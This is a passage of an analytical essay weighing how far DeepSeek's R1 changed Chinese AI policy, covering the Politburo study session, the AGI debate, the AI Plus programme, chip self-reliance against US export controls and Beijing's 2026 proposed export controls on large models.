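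Paul Triolo of the Asia Society Policy Institute saw more change. He called Xi's demand for Chinese chips and software a "direct response" to American policy and to a fear of falling behind in AI. He thought China's leaders increasingly believed that the United States was racing to artificial general intelligence (AGI) to gain a decisive advantage over China. Triolo mentioned the "DeepSeek effect" but stressed American causes. His account also conflicts with the claim that R1 made China's leaders confident, because he thought they saw an existential threat.

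Singer, in the same forum, called Xi's words on risk his most direct acknowledgement of AI safety concerns to date. Wagner and Zhou agreed that the language was stronger but thought the speech "amplifies rather than redirects" existing policy. ChinaTalk suggested that the wording on risk may have come from documents that a new Chinese AI safety association circulated at a summit in Paris in February, because the phrasing was similar. Chinese safety specialists are a likelier source than DeepSeek for that part of the speech.

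Trivium China's *Politburo holds a second AI study session after seven years* (2025) made the firmest claim for DeepSeek's influence, arguing that the company's success had "propelled AI to the top" of the technology agenda. It also predicted a wave of central and local support, much of it wasteful. The claim about DeepSeek concerns AI's priority, which may have risen even though Beijing's goals stayed the same. The main evidence for it is the session's timing.

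ChinaTalk infers from the date of the AI session that party staff may have begun planning it in January 2025, because preparation can take about three months. The inference is reasonable but rests on a single professor's experience in 2013. R1 came out 95 days before the session, which left barely enough time for three months of preparation. If Zheng needed a few weeks longer, the planning began before R1, though perhaps after V3.

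The National AI Fund and tighter US chip controls also came in January, and either could have prompted a session on AI. ChinaTalk itself suggests that Xi may have wanted to explain the new funding programmes. It also notes that the session came about two and a half years after ChatGPT, roughly the interval between AlphaGo's victory over Lee Sedol and the 2018 session, though two cases are too few to establish a pattern. DeepSeek probably helped prompt the Politburo session, but the timing cannot show that it was the main reason.

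### Confidence and control

Singer and Sheehan make a fuller version of the shift argument in a July 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment. They argue that Chinese AI policy depends on how confident leaders are in the country's technology. Leaders loosen rules and use technology to help the economy grow when they feel behind, and tighten control when they feel strong. Economic growth also matters, they argue, because a healthy economy makes it easier to tighten control.

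They divide the years since 2017 into four periods. Until early 2020 leaders thought China was catching up, and investment rose quickly with little regulation. From 2020 to late 2022 Chinese firms dominated the world market for facial recognition, and the economy grew by 8.4% in 2021. Regulators stopped the payments company Ant Group from listing on the stock market, fined Alibaba $2.8 billion and wrote rules for recommendation algorithms.

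The third period began with ChatGPT, when China was behind in AI and its economy was weak. In April 2023 the internet regulator proposed requiring AI developers to guarantee that all their training data and outputs were true and accurate. Scholars and companies objected, and the regulator published a milder version three months later. The fourth period began with R1. Singer and Sheehan think R1 restored the leadership's confidence while the economy was still weak, so the two pressures pushed policy in opposite directions for the first time since 2017.

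Authorities in Zhejiang, DeepSeek's home province, reportedly screened investors before they could meet the company's leaders and told headhunters to stop recruiting its staff. Some employees reportedly handed over their passports because they had access to information that might count as state secrets. Officials also told leading AI researchers to avoid travelling to the United States.

DeepSeek's success must have caused at least the measures aimed at the company, since officials had no reason to guard an obscure firm this way. It is less certain that confidence was the motive, because a government that feared losing its few leading researchers to foreign rivals would have done the same. Another cited example, the rules adopted in March 2025 for labelling AI-generated content, is weaker still, because China had required some labels since January 2023.

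Singer and Sheehan also report that venture capital funding for Chinese AI start-ups fell by nearly half in the first quarter of 2025 from a year earlier. They cite the drop as evidence that the economy was still weak. It also means that R1 did not set off a rush of private investment. State firms and local governments led the new projects. But the state had become the main source of venture money before R1, so its prominence in 2025 continued an older trend.

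Most of the paper is compatible with the continuity argument. The paper explains how tightly the party controls technology companies, while the continuity argument is about whether Beijing wants key technologies made at home. Xi could want that throughout all four periods and still treat Alibaba harshly in one and gently in the next. The restrictions on DeepSeek employees' passports involve both party control and self-reliance. Once a Chinese company had built something that others might want to take, the state began to protect the people who had built it. This was a new way to pursue self-reliance, though at first it applied to very few people.

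### Whether frontier AI became a goal

If DeepSeek had persuaded Beijing to pursue AGI, it would have changed China's goal as well as its methods. *Full Stack* (Chan, Smith and colleagues, 2025), a paper for the American think tank RAND, describes a broader aim of leading the world in AI by 2030, with state support for everything from chips to applications. The 2017 AI plan had set the same deadline. Kyle Chan, the lead author, argued more explicitly in *Does China care about AGI?* (Chan, 2026) that Chinese policymakers were not racing to AGI, although Liang and other company founders openly were. Chan repeated this judgement to a committee of the US Congress in April 2026.

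Johnson takes the opposite view in the Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy*, published in October 2025. He traces the aim to a phrase in the 2017 plan about "general" AI models and theory. Chan cites the same phrase but notes that it appears only once, in passing. They also disagree about its meaning, since the Chinese term can refer to AGI in the American sense or to general-purpose AI, as opposed to a system built for one task. After the Politburo used the term in 2023, an article in the *People's Daily*, the party's newspaper, explained it by contrasting it with single-task AI. But the article also described a machine that could generalise in a human-like way, which gives Johnson some support.

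Johnson's best evidence is that the Beijing city government and the science ministry backed a research institute devoted to general AI in 2020, and that the city promised in 2023 to explore "new paths" towards it. Chan, by contrast, argues that a country in a race would import every advanced chip it could get, take control of private data centres and keep its best models secret. China's central government was cautious about Nvidia's chips, left the data centres with their owners and promoted open models.

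Chan's evidence is stronger on national priorities because it concerns costly choices, whereas a city can fund an institute without committing the whole country. Johnson argues that DeepSeek's R1 made AGI look attainable and that Xi tacitly endorsed AGI at a session in April 2025. But Xi did not mention AGI there, and ChinaTalk called the readout a "continuation of ambiguity" on the subject. Even Johnson says officials had adopted the aim years before R1, and Chan says they still had not adopted it a year after R1.

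## What Beijing did next, August 2025 to December 2026

### How one clause became a programme

AI Plus was a single clause in March 2024 and a paragraph in March 2025. The State Council filled in the detail in *Deepening the Implementation of the “Artificial Intelligence+” Initiative* (2025), which it completed on 21 August 2025 and published five days later. The document calls for China to use AI in six broad areas: science, industry, consumption, public welfare, government and international cooperation. By 2027 the "penetration rate" of new smart devices and AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with little supervision) should pass 70%, according to the Shanghai government's *Initiative on AI hailed as growth catalyst* (2025). The target for 2030 is over 90%. By 2035 China should have entered a new stage of "intelligent economy and intelligent society".

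The United States Studies Centre's *Intelligent everything* presents AI Plus as a continuation of the 2017 AI plan, which had the same 2030 horizon. The Council's support for open-source AI also had a precedent in that plan. But the Council changed its measure of success from the size of the AI industry in yuan to how widely people and companies used AI. China could reach 90% penetration with devices and agents that run on American chips, so the headline targets are better evidence of a drive to spread AI than of a drive for self-reliance.

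AI Plus, which Singer and Sheehan had described as a mere slogan, now had detailed policies behind it. The Council's policy covered intellectual property in training data, access to publicly funded datasets, financial support and future AI legislation, according to Geopolitechs' *China releases AI Plus policy*. Ministries then wrote their own versions. The state planning commission (NDRC) and the energy regulator (NEA) issued *Promoting the High-Quality Development of “Artificial Intelligence+” Energy* (2025). A plan for manufacturing, translated in CSET's *Implementation Opinions on the “AI + Manufacturing” Special Initiative*, includes a promise to select 1,000 benchmark enterprises.

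The Council named no company in its August document, which is normal for such a text, so the omission of DeepSeek proves little. The timing is more informative. In 2015 the government announced a similar initiative, Internet Plus, in the March Government Work Report and issued the full directive about four months later. AI Plus took seventeen months, ten of them before R1. Officials were evidently in no great hurry in 2024, and DeepSeek may have sped up the project, although a directive issued seven months after R1 was hardly a rapid response.

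In the Government Work Report of 5 March 2026, the premier promised to expand AI Plus and encourage large-scale commercial use of AI in key sectors, according to Xinhua's *China to advance smart economy, promote digital, intelligent development* (2026). A week later the legislature passed the 15th Five-Year Plan, the main guide to Chinese policy until 2030. The plan aims for core digital industries to make up 12.5% of GDP by 2030, according to Tech Jacks Solutions' *China's 15th Five-Year Plan Embeds AI Across Its Entire Economy*. The previous plan, adopted in 2021, had set a target of 10% for 2025 and promised support for open-source communities.

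In the draft, the government said it would "explore development paths" of artificial general intelligence, in Xinhua's translation, which bears on the dispute between Chan and Johnson about AGI. Johnson had relied partly on a city's promise, and he can now cite a national text. But the drafters listed the aim alongside AI agents, robots and other technologies, and a promise to explore is a weak commitment for a country said to be racing to AGI.

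Many researchers found the plan more confident than its predecessor, according to MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026). One of them, Meicen Sun, recalled that five years earlier Chinese science policymakers had felt "we are still doing the catching up". The government promised "extraordinary measures" in AI, quantum technology and other advanced fields. The change in tone fits the shift argument, but comparing the plan with the 2021 one cannot show how much DeepSeek contributed. DigiChina notes in a forum on the plan that it is the first since today's kind of AI became popular and since the United States and its partners restricted advanced chips. Progress in electric cars, batteries and chips over those five years could also have made planners more confident.

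### New money beside the old

In March 2025, six weeks after DeepSeek released R1, the head of the state planning commission announced a national venture capital guidance fund. A guidance fund puts state money into other investment funds to attract money from local governments and private investors. The central government launched this one in December 2025 with 100 billion yuan and hopes it will draw in a total of about a trillion yuan over twenty years.

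The trillion yuan is an ambition. The central government has committed only 100 billion, less than a third of the capital of the third Big Fund. The new fund is meant for young technology companies in general, so AI will get only part of it. Even a trillion yuan over twenty years would be modest next to what Chinese government venture funds had already invested.

The fund changed how the central government supports risky young companies, because the Big Fund had mostly backed established chipmakers. But the State Council's guidelines of early January 2025 had already called for that change. DeepSeek gave officials an excellent example of what a small private company could do, and it may have helped them win support for the fund. But DeepSeek had grown without state venture capital, so it was an odd example to use in arguing for it.

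DeepSeek eventually raised private money, reportedly $15 billion from the internet company Tencent and the battery maker CATL in October 2026, according to *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (Stan, 2026). At recent exchange rates, that is about as much as the central government's whole contribution to the guidance fund.

### From buying Chinese chips to refusing American ones

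Chinese officials had wanted domestic chips for AI since at least 2017, and they had occasionally forced buyers to rely less on foreign chips. In May 2023, for example, the internet regulator barred operators of critical infrastructure from buying memory chips from the American company Micron. In mid-2025 officials began to put similar pressure on private AI companies, which wanted Nvidia's products and had few equal substitutes.

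US policy changed direction several times over the same months. According to the newsletter AI Central, the Biden administration tightened the chip controls every year after 2022, and the Trump administration withdrew one major rule in May 2025 and relaxed others that December. The table lists the main American steps beside the Chinese ones. Those marked "reportedly" are based on press reports, and Beijing has not published the orders.

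| Period | Washington | Beijing |
|---|---|---|
| April to May 2025 | Requires licences for the H20, a chip Nvidia made for China; withdraws the three-tier rule on AI computing | Xi calls for an "autonomously controllable" system of AI hardware and software |
| July to September 2025 | Agrees to let Nvidia sell the H20 again | Summons Nvidia over the H20's security; reportedly tells companies to stop buying another Nvidia chip |
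| November 2025 to January 2026 | Opens the way for sales of the more powerful H200 | Reportedly bans foreign AI chips from new state-funded data centres, then tells customs officials to stop the H200 |
| October to November 2026 | Restricts some advanced computing outside China | Proposes export controls on Chinese AI chip design |

Beijing became stricter about foreign chips as Washington loosened its export controls. In January 2026, China could buy better chips than its own, as the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) describes, but Chinese officials reportedly obstructed the purchases. This is a problem for the simplest version of the American explanation, in which China turns to its own chips because it cannot buy better ones.

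A fuller version of that explanation still holds. Washington had banned the H20 and allowed it again within about three months, so Chinese officials had good reason to think any permission was temporary. In July 2025 the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, also said on television that the aim of such sales was to get Chinese developers addicted to American technology. AP's *Nvidia loses its AI chip edge in China* (2026) describes a similar sequence for the H200: American controls first delayed sales, and by the time Donald Trump agreed to allow them, Beijing had turned to promoting chips from Huawei and its rivals. The ban had given Chinese chipmakers customers they could lose if American sales resumed.

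DeepSeek's role in this is harder to identify. R1 made it plausible that Chinese companies could do without the newest American hardware, which may have made a refusal look feasible. But DeepSeek had trained V3 on Nvidia's H800, so its success didn't prove that Chinese chips could train such a model. In August 2025 the Financial Times reported that officials had encouraged DeepSeek to train its next model on Huawei's chips, but that persistent technical problems had made it return to Nvidia's. In July 2026 Reuters reported that DeepSeek was working on its own AI chip. Both reports show DeepSeek adapting to the chip policy, without suggesting that it inspired the policy.

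Nvidia's share of AI chips for Chinese data centres fell to 34% in the first half of 2026, while Huawei's reached 28%, according to figures from the research firm IDC in TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026). Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, puts the company's share before the American ban at about 95%. Nvidia still shipped 678,000 of these chips in China in those six months, down 44% from a year earlier, according to China Money Network's *Huawei Gains Ground in China’s AI Chip Market, Nvidia’s Share Falls* (2026). Chinese companies need official approval to import the models that Washington allows, so Beijing appears to be rationing American chips rather than shutting them out. It is unclear from these figures how much of Nvidia's decline is due to Beijing's pressure and how much to the American controls.

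Market share also overstates how self-reliant Chinese AI has become. Li (2026), in *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training*, finds that Nvidia keeps its lead in the most demanding work. Engineers at a Shanghai conference in July 2026 repeatedly described Huawei's chips as about two generations behind the best, according to the Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026). Developers of the strongest Chinese models therefore still relied largely on Nvidia-class hardware, accessed through partners abroad.

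Washington has since restricted that route as well. Its latest limits cover some computing outside China and could delay a new model from the Chinese developer Z.ai into 2027, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Limits on Advanced AI Computing Could Delay Z.AI and Moonshot AI* (2026). It is unclear how consistently Washington will enforce its controls. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December 2026, sets out a choice between bargaining with China and strict enforcement, and predicts something in between. That uncertainty is itself a reason for Chinese planners to keep buying from Huawei.

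### Guarding Chinese models

Until 2026 the argument about self-reliance was mostly about what China had to import, but that year officials also began to restrict what could leave the country. In April the state planning commission ordered the American company Meta to undo its $2 billion purchase of Manus, an AI start-up with Chinese founders. In June the authorities tightened the rules on overseas deals that involve Chinese technology or data. Further restrictions were still under discussion in July, when The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026), a Reuters story based on three unnamed sources, reported that the commerce ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai. They discussed limiting foreign access to the most advanced Chinese models, including open and unreleased ones. One of the sources said officials had also considered treating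 leaks of AI technology as a national security offence.

In public, however, Xi told the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July that China would promote its open-source models and help other countries develop AI, according to Tan's *China wants the world to use its AI* (2026). The heads of Chinese AI companies told the Asia Society that they had felt no government pressure to close their models. On 21 July, the Financial Times reported that regulators were consulting chip firms as well, according to Trivium China's *China is still mulling model controls* (2026).

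The ministries of commerce and science confirmed much of this on 16 October 2026, when they proposed adding 23 AI technologies to China's catalogue of technologies that are banned from export or need a licence. Under the draft, a large model would need an export licence if it was trained with more than 10^26 operations, had more than two trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), or ranked among the ten most capable in the world. Stan reports these limits from a post by Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to the state broadcaster. *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks* (Chan, 2026), an AP report, reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-Max both exceed the parameter limit. The draft would ban the export of models trained on what the state classes as "core data", whatever their size.

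The exemptions are wide. A foreign customer could still use a restricted model through an app, a website or a direct connection to the developer's servers. The commerce ministry told Xie and Huang (2026), in *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*, that companies that publish a model openly would get a licence almost automatically and that technology already in the public domain would be exempt. The rules would mainly burden companies that want to install a restricted model on computers abroad. Catherine Thorbecke, in The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), concludes that Beijing is making clear it can cut off the supply, though it is not doing so.

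Exporters have had to register certain transfers since 16 October, but the rest of the package awaits final rules, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). Yuyuan Tantian's *谭谈：“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事* reports that DeepSeek and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, completed the registration within a week and received permission to publish their models and license them abroad. The public comment period closed on 15 November, and the ministries had apparently not issued a final version by early December.

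### Whether the export controls are a real shift

A government restricts the export of things it thinks others want and cannot easily make. China would have had little reason to guard its language models in 2023, when its developers were trying to catch up with ChatGPT. State media come close to saying this. Analysts in Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) explain that China used to rely on imported technology and now both imports and exports it. Similarly, when the ministries added battery technologies to the same catalogue in July 2025, CSET's introduction to MOFCOM and MOST's *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export* (2025) took this as a sign that China was confident of leading the world in them.

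The new rules are the best evidence for the shift argument in the period after R1. AI Plus and spending on chips protect China from being cut off, whereas with export controls on models, China could cut foreigners off. The change also has a traceable connection to DeepSeek. Officials first restricted travel by its employees in early 2025, later extended the curbs to leading AI staff at other private companies, and then moved on to company sales and the models themselves.

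The catalogue is much older than R1. The ministries have revised it repeatedly since 2001, and in August 2020 they added algorithms that recommend content to users, just as Washington was trying to force a sale of the video app TikTok. Beijing had therefore restricted one kind of AI that foreigners wanted before R1 existed. The commerce ministry calls the latest revision routine and says it is not aimed at any country. That is hard to accept as a description of the first version to cover large models, but the same draft also covers solar panels and gene therapy, which have nothing to do with DeepSeek.

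Several events in 2026 were also closer in time to the decision than R1 was. According to Yuyuan Tantian, officials began drafting in the first half of that year, which was at least eleven months after R1. Two of Reuters' sources said the authorities were deeply worried about Mythos, an Anthropic model that is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and feared that Washington would use it against China. In June the US government had itself temporarily barred foreigners from Anthropic's best models. The commerce ministry's stated reasons fit this account. It stressed AI that writes malicious code and the danger of such tools reaching hostile groups, and did not mention DeepSeek.

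The drafters also set the numerical limits with the much larger models of 2026 in mind. R1 has 671 billion parameters, about a third of the proposed threshold, and DeepSeek trained it with far fewer than 10^26 operations. In January 2025 it might have needed a licence only because it was then among the ten best models in the world, and as an open release it would have received one almost at once. DeepSeek did a great deal to create the foreign demand for Chinese AI that makes such controls worth having, but the American restrictions and the fear of Mythos better explain their timing.

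Even the idea of using foreign dependence as a weapon predated DeepSeek. In April 2020 Xi told a party commission that China should make international supply chains more dependent on it, so that it could deter foreigners from cutting off its supplies. At the time, China had no AI model that foreigners depended on.
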